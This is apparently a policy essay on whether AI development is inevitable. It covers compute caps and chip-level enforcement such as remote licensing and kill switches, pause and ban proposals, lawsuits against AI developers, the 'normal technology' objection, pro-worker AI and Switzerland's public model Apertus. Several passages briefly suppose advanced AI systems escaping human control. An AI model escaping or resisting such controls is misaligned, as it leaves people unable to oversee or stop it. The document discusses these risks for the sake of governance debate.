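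Brennan and colleagues have a better answer based on law. They point to Nvidia's attempt to buy the chip designer Arm, which collapsed in 2022 under pressure from regulators. Arm later went public and did well on its own. No economy of scale had required the merger. Brennan and colleagues were also encouraged by the US government's antitrust cases against Google and Meta, but these have since gone less well for the government. In September 2025 a judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with its search engine. Meta won its case two months later.

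Even where one large supplier is cheapest, people still have to decide who should own it and what rules it should follow. Chicago and London organised electricity very differently, and many places have regulated private utilities or brought them into public ownership, as some people now propose for AI. The critics' claim is therefore stronger as an account of how concentrated power is protected than of how it arose. Talk of inevitability may discourage people from regulating the large cloud companies, although it did not create them. Researchers have begun to study whether it has discouraged regulation, using the records of US Senate hearings.

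### When critics sound like determinists

Neff writes of AI's "inherent tendencies toward centralization and control". If those tendencies are inherent, reform looks hopeless, and Neff has accepted the determinism she set out to oppose. Brennan and colleagues similarly write of AI's "inherent pathologies", a few pages after insisting that the present path isn't inevitable.

Predictions of this kind have a poor record. Winner quotes the environmentalist Denis Hayes, who thought safe reliance on nuclear power might be possible only in a totalitarian state. France later got most of its electricity from reactors and has remained a democracy. Neff admits that she and her colleagues made the opposite error in the early years of the internet, when they expected digital technology to liberate people and did not foresee that it would centralise power. She also notes that historians largely reject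 Winner's most famous example, the story that the planner Robert Moses built low bridges on Long Island to keep poor and Black people off the roads to its beaches.

Winner also allowed for a weaker and more defensible position, that a technology can be "strongly compatible" with a particular kind of politics without requiring it. Training frontier models is strongly compatible with large companies, because few others can pay for it. A government could still limit what those companies do, or pay for models of its own, though it would have to work against the companies' cost advantage. Neff herself ends by calling for digital technologies to be rebuilt around democratic accountability, which makes sense only if centralisation can be resisted.

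Workers have already won a say in some of the design choices that Winner had in mind. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, the union of American film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days. Its new contract lets writers use AI if the studio agrees. Studios cannot force writers to use it, and cannot treat a machine's draft as a writer's work in order to pay the writer less. Most American workers have no union, which Hanna concedes limits how far this example can spread.

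## The view that AI development can be slowed or stopped

The concentration of the AI industry worries critics, but it also makes the industry easier to control. To slow frontier AI, a government would need to watch perhaps a dozen companies, rather than the millions of people it would have to watch to stop the spread of a small computer program. These companies depend on a chip supply chain that has only one or two firms at several stages, and they run the chips in data centers that can use as much electricity as a city.

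### Compute as a control point

Compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, is the obvious thing to control. Chips are physical goods that inspectors can count, whereas software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders in seconds. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium, because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. He argues that not building powerful general AI is in a sense easy, because the only known way to build it requires an enormous computation.

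Aguirre estimates that about 1,000 H100 chips, Nvidia's main AI chip in 2023 and 2024, can perform 10^18 operations a second. At that rate, they would need nearly four months to complete 10^25 operations. To complete 10^27 in the same time, a developer would need 100,000 chips running continuously. Including cooling, those chips would draw roughly 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. A company could hardly hide that much power use from its own government.

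Unlike uranium, chips can also help to enforce a limit. Each chip can hold a secret cryptographic key and use it to sign messages. A regulator could send the chip a message and time the signed reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Other features could limit the size of a cluster by letting each chip connect only to approved chips, or could make a chip stop working unless the regulator kept renewing its licence.

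Phones already use similar hardware to lock themselves after a theft, and Aguirre thinks existing AI chips contain enough of it for a first version. But a government trying to break the locks on chips in its own territory would have far more time and money than the thieves that phone makers mainly try to stop. Aguirre accepts that lasting protection would require changes to later generations of chips.

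### Aguirre's plan

Aguirre defines AGI by three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous and AlphaFold is highly intelligent, but both are narrow. He thinks the worst dangers come from systems that are strong in all three, and his plan gets stricter as a system approaches that combination.

The proposal would first cap the computation used to train and run AI models. No one could train a model with more than 10^27 operations or run one at more than 10^20 operations a second. No developer had reached the training cap by March 2025. The second cap would limit how much work a finished system can do in a given time. Developers would also have to report any model trained with more than 10^25 operations or run at more than 10^18 operations a second.

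A developer might try to get around the training cap by training a second model on the answers of a first. Under Aguirre's accounting rules, the compute of both would count, so if the first took 9 × 10^26 operations and the second took 2 × 10^26, the second would count as 1.1 × 10^27 and break the law. However, he would not count trial models that people inspect and discard, so a company could train twenty models just under the cap and keep the best one.

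Below the caps, the permission developers would need would depend on the system's properties. In the table, a "safety case" is a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
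| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety and security plan | Guaranteed limits on the risk of major harm, and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Above either cap | Prohibited until an international agreement raises the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

Writing such rules takes years, so Aguirre would first change liability law. Developers of systems that are strong in all three properties would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful. Liability would also be joint and several, which lets an injured person recover the whole sum from any one of the companies responsible. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Ordinary liability would still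 apply to systems that were weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably safe, and to models at no more than a tenth of the caps. Aguirre hopes that companies facing these terms would wait to build full AGI until they could control it.

The United States would act first by asking every company that uses American chips to stop any training run above 10^27 operations. It could withdraw the request if other countries refused to do the same. Within about a year it would require registration and new security features on chips. Then it would negotiate with China and other chip-making countries to create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to raise or lower the cap. Aguirre thinks such an agreement would work only if China and the United States had each decided for its own reasons not to build superintelligence. Whether rival states could verify it is a separate problem.

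A fixed cap on computation would become less effective as algorithms improved. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year, and admits that a limit would not stay useful for long if the same were true of the most capable models. *Beyond the Threshold*, a forum post on the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations, adds that developers can greatly improve a finished model by fine-tuning it or by letting it compute for longer before it answers. Aguirre's rules count both kinds of computation, but an adjustment that added a lot of capability with little computation would barely raise the total.

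Training compute is more reliable as a trigger for inspection than as a cap. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* discusses using it to help regulators decide which models need attention. Mistakes are then less serious, because a harmless model above the threshold only has to pass an inspection, whereas a cap would prevent anyone from building it.

### Pacing, pauses and bans

"Slowing AI" can refer to several policies. Suppose a company plans to start training a much more capable model in January. Under pacing, it might have to spend three months on tests first. Under a six-month pause, it would have to wait until July, along with everyone else. A conditional ban would last until the company or the world met some condition, such as producing evidence that the model would be safe, while a permanent ban would stay in place regardless. Aguirre proposes a conditional ban above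 his caps and a licensing system below them, and he says people may one day choose to build a form of AGI they can control.

Until a few years ago, even people who feared that AI would kill everyone seldom discussed any of these policies. In *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, Grace (December 2022) argued that if somebody might build such a machine, trying to prevent that was an obvious thing to consider. She remarked that people had "like eighteen reasons to dismiss this idea out of hand" (quoted in peterhartree, *Katja Grace*, 2022).

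Grace noticed that people in AI safety were eager to make enormous efforts on technical work that looked enormously hard, but gave up on slowing AI when that looked hard. She argued that it was far from obvious that persuading people to wait would be harder than designing a safe version of a machine that could take over the world, and doing so before anyone built an unsafe one. In effect, she accused the people with the most reason to keep the option open of ruling it out too early. Her claim rests largely on her impressions of her own field, and people sometimes dismiss an idea quickly because it is bad, but if they had good reasons, they could have written them down for others to check.

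Three months later, the Future of Life Institute published its open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed. No leading company announced a pause in response, and no government imposed one. Voluntary restraint clearly failed, but this is weak evidence about what a law could do. The letter also didn't explain how to measure whether a model was more powerful than GPT-4. Aguirre's limits, which are set in computing operations, were partly meant to fix this.

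In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full text of the one-sentence statement. The ban would stay until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, stressed that this was not a temporary pause like the one sought in 2023. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000 people had signed.

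Such different people can agree on one sentence more easily than on a law. The statement leaves open who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus and how much public support would count as strong. If a third of researchers never accepted that superintelligence was safe, the conditional ban could become permanent. Aguirre's cap is more precise, but it could ban large computations that are harmless and miss a dangerous system that needed less compute.

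The latest attempt is a lawsuit in which the consumer group Public Citizen and three other non-profits asked a San Francisco court on 12 November 2026 to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing new models. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, quotes their complaint that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable". According to Slashdot's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026), the halt would last until the companies could deal with the dangers, so it would be a conditional ban.

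The plaintiffs rely on California's unfair competition law. They argue that the companies have created a public nuisance, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) adds that the plaintiffs consider recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI unlawful in themselves. Private groups can sue under the unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property, which probably explains why the plaintiffs say that AI's dangers forced them to divert resources from other work. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

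A judge could act sooner than Congress, but a court order would bind only the companies in the case, so their rivals could continue. State governments have asked for narrower orders. Florida wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want a court to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

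OpenAI had by then paused some of its training without a court order. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites as reasons the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. Liu (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold after that. The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) reported another pause in late September, and a spokesman said OpenAI would not resume training its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

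These pauses show a company slowing down at least as clearly as Anthropic's six-week delay does, but outsiders can't easily judge them. Liu quotes readers who suspected that laboratories could start citing safety to explain disappointing training runs. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Compulsory reporting of the kind Aguirre proposes would at least let a regulator check whether a company had really stopped training.

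### The objection from "normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, deny that superintelligence is inevitable and oppose drastic proposals to prevent it. They set out their position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades. They distinguish inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. Each step has its own limits on how fast it can happen, so they expect even a sudden leap in capabilities to have gradual effects. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, because human power comes from using tools, and people will use AI as one. They also reject technological determinism and expect people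 and organisations to stay in control.

They therefore worry more about what people will do with AI than about AI escaping control. Restricting powerful models to a few approved companies would give those companies, and the officials who supervise them, even more power. It would also create single points of failure. If most hospitals and banks relied on the same two or three models, one flaw could expose them all, much as flaws in Windows let worms spread around the world in the early 2000s. If a dangerous model leaked despite these restrictions, society would be badly protected because nobody would have prepared other defences.

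They prefer resilience, making society better able to withstand and recover from harm wherever it comes from. For example, a restriction on access might have a 10 per cent chance of failing, while five weaker defences, such as software patches, backup systems and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, might each have a 40 per cent chance. If their failures were independent, the chance that all five would fail would be 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent. The chance would be much higher if one very capable attacker could defeat them all by the same method.

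In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nuclear non-proliferation was somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. They say AI has no equivalent bottleneck, since its core techniques are well known and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones. If restrictions gain only a few months, governments that depend on them will keep needing stricter ones, such as limits on open-weight models or on the movement of researchers.

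They accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, that controls on chip exports are a modest measure, and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They also admit that the US government has done little to build resilience, and warn that it may be forced into harsher and less effective measures if it doesn't do more. These concessions soften their position, but they still oppose making restriction the main defence.

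People who take the dangers of advanced AI more seriously can share this objection. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks rapid progress would create a serious misuse problem. But she concludes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a strict regime would be ineffective and damaging to freedom. She would rather make good use of the "adaptation buffer", the time between when a dangerous capability first appears and when it spreads to everyone.

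### How advocates of limits can reply

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by oliviahelens, grants that they may be close to right about the labour market in 2035. It calls biosecurity the most concrete catastrophic risk, and argues that events have already falsified, or soon will falsify, some of their predictions about forecasting and persuasion. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt AI. Slow adoption is therefore a reason to expect employment to change gradually, but not to feel safe from an engineered disease.

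People disagree about whether AI has a physical bottleneck partly because they have different dangers in mind. Aguirre wants to stop anyone from training a far more capable model, which takes a vast number of chips. Kapoor and Narayanan mostly discuss keeping existing capabilities away from criminals, who could download a model and run it on a few machines. Limits on compute could prevent very large training runs, but they would do little about a model already on the internet. The short lag between open and closed models also matters less if nobody trains the more capable model, because followers would have nothing to copy.

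Resilience would also be of limited use against a superintelligent system that nobody could control. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the idea of such a system makes sense, but a government that thinks there is even a 5 per cent chance they are wrong needs a defence against it. Resilience takes time to build, too. Hospitals and power companies cannot replace old software in a few weeks, so slower frontier development would help by giving them more time, as would testing before release.

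The worry that a cap would concentrate power is harder to answer. A cap would restrain the largest developers most, since few others could afford to reach it, and Aguirre thinks it is compatible with decentralised and public AI. But small companies would struggle to pay for audits and safety cases, and a regulator that could switch off chips remotely would have extraordinary power. Aguirre concedes that this looks a lot like nationalising computation, though he prefers it to governments taking over the most powerful AI itself. He suggests chips could require signed permission from several regulators. If each licence needed signatures from three of five regulators, no single government could shut down the world's AI, but any three could agree to let themselves exceed the cap.

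## The view that AI could be built differently, including as a public service

A cap on computing power would limit how capable AI models become, but companies would still decide what to build them for. Saying that AI is "coming" obscures that choice, as well as the choice of how fast to develop it. Developers can use the same research to build software that replaces nurses or software that lets nurses do more, and either a company or a public body can own the result. Even people who expect AI to keep advancing whatever anyone does can debate what it should be for and who should own it.

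### Helping workers or replacing them

In their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argued that new machines do not automatically raise most people's pay. Real wages in Britain hardly grew during the first decades of the Industrial Revolution, while factory owners became rich. Pay rose later, after new industries created new kinds of work and workers gained some bargaining power. Acemoglu and Johnson concluded that societies can steer technology towards uses that make labour more valuable.

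The economist David Autor has since joined them in applying the idea to AI. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Many useful technologies fail this test. Automation gives a worker's task to a machine, and a tool that lets novices do an expert's job may raise the novices' pay while lowering the expert's. Only technologies that create new tasks requiring new skills are, in their view, unambiguously good for workers. Electricians, for example, had to learn to plan and maintain fibre-optic cables and heating systems that sense whether a room is occupied.

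Their main example is the aircraft mechanic. The United States had 161,000 of them in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. One imaginary AI tool uses a hard-hat camera to dictate every step, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can service a plane. Another uses a trained mechanic's photographs and notes to suggest which tests to run, fills in the paperwork and creates practice cases, rather like a flight simulator. Both could run on the same underlying model and save the airline money, but the first would make the mechanic's training nearly worthless, while the second would make it more useful.

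Acemoglu and colleagues think companies build too few tools of the second kind, partly because automation looks more profitable and partly because many AI researchers regard AGI as the highest goal of their field. They also argue that AI is better suited to collaboration than to working alone, because a machine that works alone has to be right almost every time, whereas a stethoscope or a laser level can help its user without being infallible. This argument is sound for unreliable systems but gets weaker as AI improves. If developers reach AGI, an airline will have little technical reason to keep the mechanic in charge. Whether AI can be steered towards helping workers therefore depends partly on how fast its capabilities grow.

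The economist Joshua Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI?*, sees a paradox in the definition of pro-worker AI. Expertise commands high pay partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people an expert's abilities also makes those abilities less valuable. Universal schooling isn't considered anti-worker, though it likewise made reading a less valuable skill for the few who already had it.

Suppose 100 experts earn $100,000 each and 200 novices earn $50,000 each, for a total of $20 million. A new tool lets the novices do the experts' job, and everyone's pay settles at $70,000. Total pay rises to $21 million, but each expert loses $30,000. If pay settles at $65,000, the total falls to $19.5 million, even though two thirds of the workers are better off. Gans is right that a "pro-worker" standard cannot settle such a case, because workers' interests conflict.

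Gans also wants advocates to identify what the market fails to price before they ask governments to favour one kind of AI. The tax system is a good candidate. In 2020 Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25 per cent or more, and equipment and software at about 5 per cent. If a job costs $100 with a worker and $110 with software, taxes at those rates raise the costs to $125 and $115.50. The company then automates, even though software costs more before tax. Officials could correct this without predicting which inventions will help whom.

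Other critics doubt that policy can do much more than that. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a blog post from a free-market think tank, argues that millions of business decisions shape a technology's effects on jobs, and that no plan from Washington can direct them. That seems right about the whole economy but is less convincing about schools and hospitals, where governments pay much of the bill and can choose which tools to buy. Acemoglu and colleagues put these two fields first among their nine policy proposals. At a Hamilton Project event on their paper, Johnson and Autor urged policymakers to use "all levers available", although Autor also spoke of steering AI "modestly" in a socially beneficial direction.

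### Narrow systems with a public goal

Governments can also choose a problem and encourage people to build AI for it. AlphaFold, the protein-folding system that Ralston offers as an alternative to superintelligence, came from a private company, but it built on decades of work by public institutions. Since 1971, biologists had used a common databank to share the protein structures they worked out. From 1994, a contest held every two years tested prediction methods on unpublished structures, so entrants could not look up the answers. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the databank and showed its accuracy in the contest. It then worked with a European public research institute to publish predictions for more than 200 million proteins for free.

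A government could copy much of this by gathering data on, say, antibiotics or crop diseases and setting a fair test. The method works best where people can check an answer against nature. Nobody has a databank of correct answers for good teaching or fair sentencing, and a contest that rewarded exam scores might produce software that drills children for exams.

Narrow systems also have to compete with general models, which are often cheap to adapt. A tool that only gives advice becomes an agent once somebody connects it to a program that carries out the advice. Keeping AI tool-like therefore takes rules about how people use it as well as how they train it. Aguirre's licensing tiers, which set lighter requirements for narrow or passive systems, would give developers a reason to keep systems that way.

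### What makes AI public

A tool that helps nurses can still belong to a company that doubles its price next year. Advocates of public AI want models, compute or data that are publicly funded, openly accessible and answerable to the public. The usual three tests come from the Public AI Network's *Public AI White Paper* (2024):

- Public access means that everybody can afford to use the technology.
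- Public accountability means that the public has ultimate control over its development.
- Permanent public goods means that funders and operators keep what they produce available for good, so that others can safely build on it.

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, proposed a similar trio the same year: public goods, public orientation and public use. Its version puts less weight on the state, since charities and companies can also contribute public goods. *Public AI* (2025), from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, stresses democratic governance and open access to critical infrastructure.

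These tests exclude some things that look public. Anyone can download Meta's Llama models, but they lack accountability because Meta decides what goes into them and can stop releasing new ones. An intelligence agency might fund a model entirely from taxes but let nobody else use it. Buying chatbot subscriptions for a ministry's staff doesn't qualify either, because it only makes the ministry a customer.

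Public AI can exist at several layers. The lowest are public supercomputers and the data that models learn from, followed by the models themselves and then the services through which people use them. Advocates often concentrate on open models, but Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) point out in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that a downloaded model does nothing until somebody supplies the compute to run it, adapts it to a purpose and supervises it. A town library, for example, could not run a model with 70 billion parameters on its front-desk computer.

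### Apertus

Switzerland has gone further than most countries in trying all four layers. In September 2025, its two federal institutes of technology (ETH Zurich and EPFL) and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus (Latin for "open"), a language model. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe in *Apertus* how they built the model.

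They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano with 10,752 Nvidia chips, and used up to 4,096 of them at once for the larger model. The training data came to 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each chip processed 723 tokens a second at full scale, so the run needed about 5.8 million hours of chip time. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report around 6 million, not counting failures and restarts. The training took 6.74 × 10^24 operations, about two thirds of the amount at which Aguirre would make developers report a model and less than a hundredth of his cap.

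At an illustrative rental price of $2.50 an hour, 6 million hours would cost $15 million. The electricity alone cost more than a million Swiss francs, according to *Compliant by design*, an article from the Swiss academy of engineering sciences (SATW). Funding for the wider programme, the Swiss AI Initiative (2026), includes 20 million francs from the body that supervises the two institutes, on top of more than 10 million chip-hours from the supercomputing centre. The grant covers 2025 to 2028, an average of 5 million francs a year, according to the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*.

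The developers used only openly available data in 1,811 languages, and about 40 per cent of it was not in English. Many website owners use a file called robots.txt to ask automated programs to stay away. The developers followed the requests they found in January 2025 and also removed those sites' pages from collections that others had made in earlier years. To keep the model from reproducing its training text, they left some tokens out of the calculation that corrects its predictions, so it never learned a passage word for word, even if the passage appeared 128 times.

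Unlike Meta or Alibaba, the Swiss team published nearly everything, including the code, the scripts that rebuild the training data, and versions of the model saved partway through training, so an outsider with enough chips could repeat the whole process.

The results were mixed. The table gives percentage scores from before the final stage of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions. Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 are open-weight models from 2024, and OLMo 2 is a fully open model from an American non-profit.

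| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language understanding (average of six tests) | 67.5 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 69.8 |
| XCOPA (cause and effect in several languages) | 69.8 | 60.1 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 65.2 | 71.9 | 75.9 | 83.3 |
| INCLUDE (regional knowledge in 44 languages) | 57.0 | 50.6 | 64.1 | 69.7 |
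| SwitzerlandQA (knowledge of Switzerland) | 60.2 | 62.4 | 68.6 | 72.7 |

Apertus had the highest score on XCOPA but scored lower than the commercial models on knowledge questions, even those about Switzerland. The smaller Apertus model scored 62.1 on the Swiss questions, slightly higher than the larger one.

The restrictions on data probably explain only part of such gaps, though people involved often blame them. OLMo 2, whose data is also public, beat Apertus on academic knowledge with fewer than half as many parameters, although OLMo 2's developers did not apply website owners' requests retroactively. Earlier experiments by some of the Swiss researchers found that honouring such requests hardly reduced small models' general knowledge, though it did hurt in specialised fields such as biomedicine. Apertus also lacked the extra reinforcement learning that had made most of its rivals better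 at mathematics and programming.

A year later, users had downloaded Apertus more than four million times. Download counts are a poor measure of use, since one engineer can download a model many times and then abandon it. Better evidence comes from Ibrahim's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026), which reports that the project knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred adapted versions. The canton of Ticino is moving its translation of administrative documents to Apertus, and the migration office, which handles personal papers in many languages, benefits most. A newsroom in Basel uses the model to search years of parliamentary transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves, according to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026).

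Other users have so far not adopted Apertus. The Zurich digital agency Liip tested it in a chatbot that answers citizens' questions and decided it wasn't ready for clients. The July 2026 update gave more useful answers and indicated more often when it had no answer, but its answers still included claims that its sources did not support. Liip's own search software caused one of the errors by retrieving an outdated population figure for Zurich.

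The clearest public benefit may be for Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, which only about 40,000 people use as their main language. In October 2026 the trade site persoenlich.com reported in *Lia Rumantscha* that Apertus had become much better at translating into Romansh, and that the Romansh speakers' association said its own translation system had helped. A company has little commercial reason to do this work for such a small market.

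Apertus passes the access test fairly easily. Its licence allows anyone to use it, even commercially, and people who can't run it themselves can try it through a free non-profit service. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) announced 115,000 chip-hours for that service at launch, spread across 20 clusters. That equals about 160 chips running for a month, so the service could handle only a small fraction of ChatGPT's users.

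It does less well on accountability. Outsiders can inspect every decision, but the researchers made them, under a board that the Swiss government appoints. The researchers did write a charter of 11 principles for how the model should handle controversial subjects, and surveyed people about it. On average, 97 per cent of those with an opinion agreed with each principle. But a principle such as preventing harm is easy to approve, and nobody asked respondents to choose between rival charters or to say how the supercomputer should be used instead.

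Nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded, but new versions depend on new money. The board's grant runs out in 2028, a year after the planned release of Apertus 2.0.

### Public budgets and private ones

Other governments have started at different layers of AI. The US National AI Research Resource offers academics compute and data. In 2023, a federal task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years to fund it. It has run as a pilot since 2024, partly on computing time donated by companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, but by the start of 2026 Congress had not passed a law to make it permanent. California's 2025 law regulating frontier AI developers also provides for CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster.

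The European Union has committed far more. Its member states are adding AI centres, called AI factories, to their public supercomputers. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the Commission also announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 universities, companies and computing centres, is building open models for European languages on a much smaller budget. Singapore has funded SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. Its developers mostly adapt other people's models, including Apertus in 2026.

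| Programme | Budget | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative | 20 million francs for 2025–28, plus over 10 million chip-hours | Apertus 1.5 released in July |
| US National AI Research Resource | Up to $35 million over five years for an operations centre, plus donated computing | Began the year as a pilot |
| CalCompute | None in its founding law | Plan due by 1 January 2027 |
| EU supercomputers and AI factories | About €10 billion for 2021–27 | 19 AI factories chosen by late 2025 |
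| EU gigafactories | €20 billion fund, with private investors expected to add more | EU changed its rules in January to allow them |
| OpenEuroLLM | €37.4 million over three years | In its second year |
| Singapore's SEA-LION | S$70 million national programme, announced in 2023 | A version built on Apertus available |

OpenAI's contract with Oracle, at $300 billion over about five years, averages $60 billion a year. At that rate, OpenAI would spend OpenEuroLLM's three-year budget in a little over six hours, and the $2.6 billion that the American task force wanted in about 16 days. The comparison is slightly unfair, because OpenAI needs much of that computing to serve paying customers and has not yet spent most of the money.

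A budget like OpenEuroLLM's is too small to train a frontier model, or to offer one free to hundreds of millions of people, but it can pay for an older level of capability. Suppose a public project has a hundredth of a leading company's training compute. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues' central estimate implies, the project could match today's leader in about 2.6 years, since 6^2.6 is roughly 100. If the true rate is threefold, it would take 4.2 years. The wait would be longer if small developers gain less from new algorithms than large ones, as they may. The leading company would also have improved its own models by then.

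The gap is also partly a political choice. The United States spends around $900 billion a year on defence, so a government that considered a public frontier model vital could pay for one. That government would then own the most capable and most dangerous kind of AI, and would face all the pressures to hurry that companies face now.

### Lagging behind the frontier

An engineer at Artificialy, a Ticino company that builds on Apertus, estimates that the model's first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Its data was already old at that point because it ended in spring 2024, according to an interview published by the software company ti&m. In *Apertus tested*, the news site heise found the model exceptionally transparent but unable to compete with the best.

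Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, replies that the project "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". For many public tasks this is a good answer. The migration office needs a faithful translation that stays inside the building, and a model that can prove theorems would be no better for this. But being two years behind would matter a great deal to a hospital if the newer model caught cancers that the older one missed.

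A government needs a good reason to train its own model when it can download a better one. Ticino could run Qwen or Llama on its own machines and keep its documents just as private, because confidentiality depends on where a model runs, not on who trained it. The advantage of a publicly trained model is that users can know what went into it. AI Singapore chose Apertus for research because its staff could see exactly which data the developers had used and how. Training a model also gives a country people who know how to do it, and some protection if Meta or Alibaba stops publishing new models. These benefits seem worth $15 million to a rich country, but spending $15 billion would be much harder to defend unless the model were good enough for many agencies to prefer it.

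Public developers can improve the feedback they get without matching the budgets of large companies, which get feedback from their own customers every day. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Apertus team arranged with Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, to receive ratings that users of Proton's AI assistant Lumo choose to share.

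### Depending on the same suppliers

Alps runs on Nvidia chips, and much of the money that governments spend on public compute goes to Nvidia, which already dominates the market. The Apertus team also built its training code on Nvidia's software and lost time to driver faults that only Nvidia could fully fix. Most people download the model from Hugging Face, an American company. To align the model with the Swiss charter, the researchers used Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to grade how well its possible answers matched the charter's principles.

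SATW calls Switzerland "fortunate" to have bought its chips before the United States restricted their export. The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that would have limited Swiss purchases, but the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply. A country is not very independent if a US government decision can cut off its supply of chips.

Owning a machine still gives a government more control than renting one. A cloud company can raise its prices or close an account in a day, but chips a government already owns keep running for years after a supplier refuses to sell it new ones. The remote licensing that Aguirre proposes would remove much of this advantage, because chips would stop working without a regulator's permission. Governments can also write contracts that let them change suppliers and publish their models in formats that run on several makes of chip.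 *European Public AI* (Tarkowski and Sieker, 2026) proposes treating AI as public digital infrastructure because Europe depends on a few foreign firms. The case for this is strongest for data and services, where public bodies already have their own records and staff. But hardly any country could make its own advanced chips within ten years.

### Sovereign AI and the race

The Swiss developers describe Apertus on its website as a model for "Sovereign AI". The term usually means that a country can run and adapt AI without permission from a foreign company or government, but politicians also use it to talk about national greatness. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said when announcing the gigafactory fund in Paris that "the AI race is far from over" and that global leadership could still be won. SATW compares Apertus to the Gauls who defy Rome in the Asterix comics.

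Sovereign AI projects can therefore repeat the race framing even when they are described as public. If every government treats a foreign lead as a threat, public money will intensify the competition, and officials may excuse weak safety rules for a national project as readily as they do for a private one. Companies also benefit from these projects. Nvidia, whose chief executive has urged every country to build its own AI, said in August 2025 that it expected more than $20 billion in sales to such projects that year.

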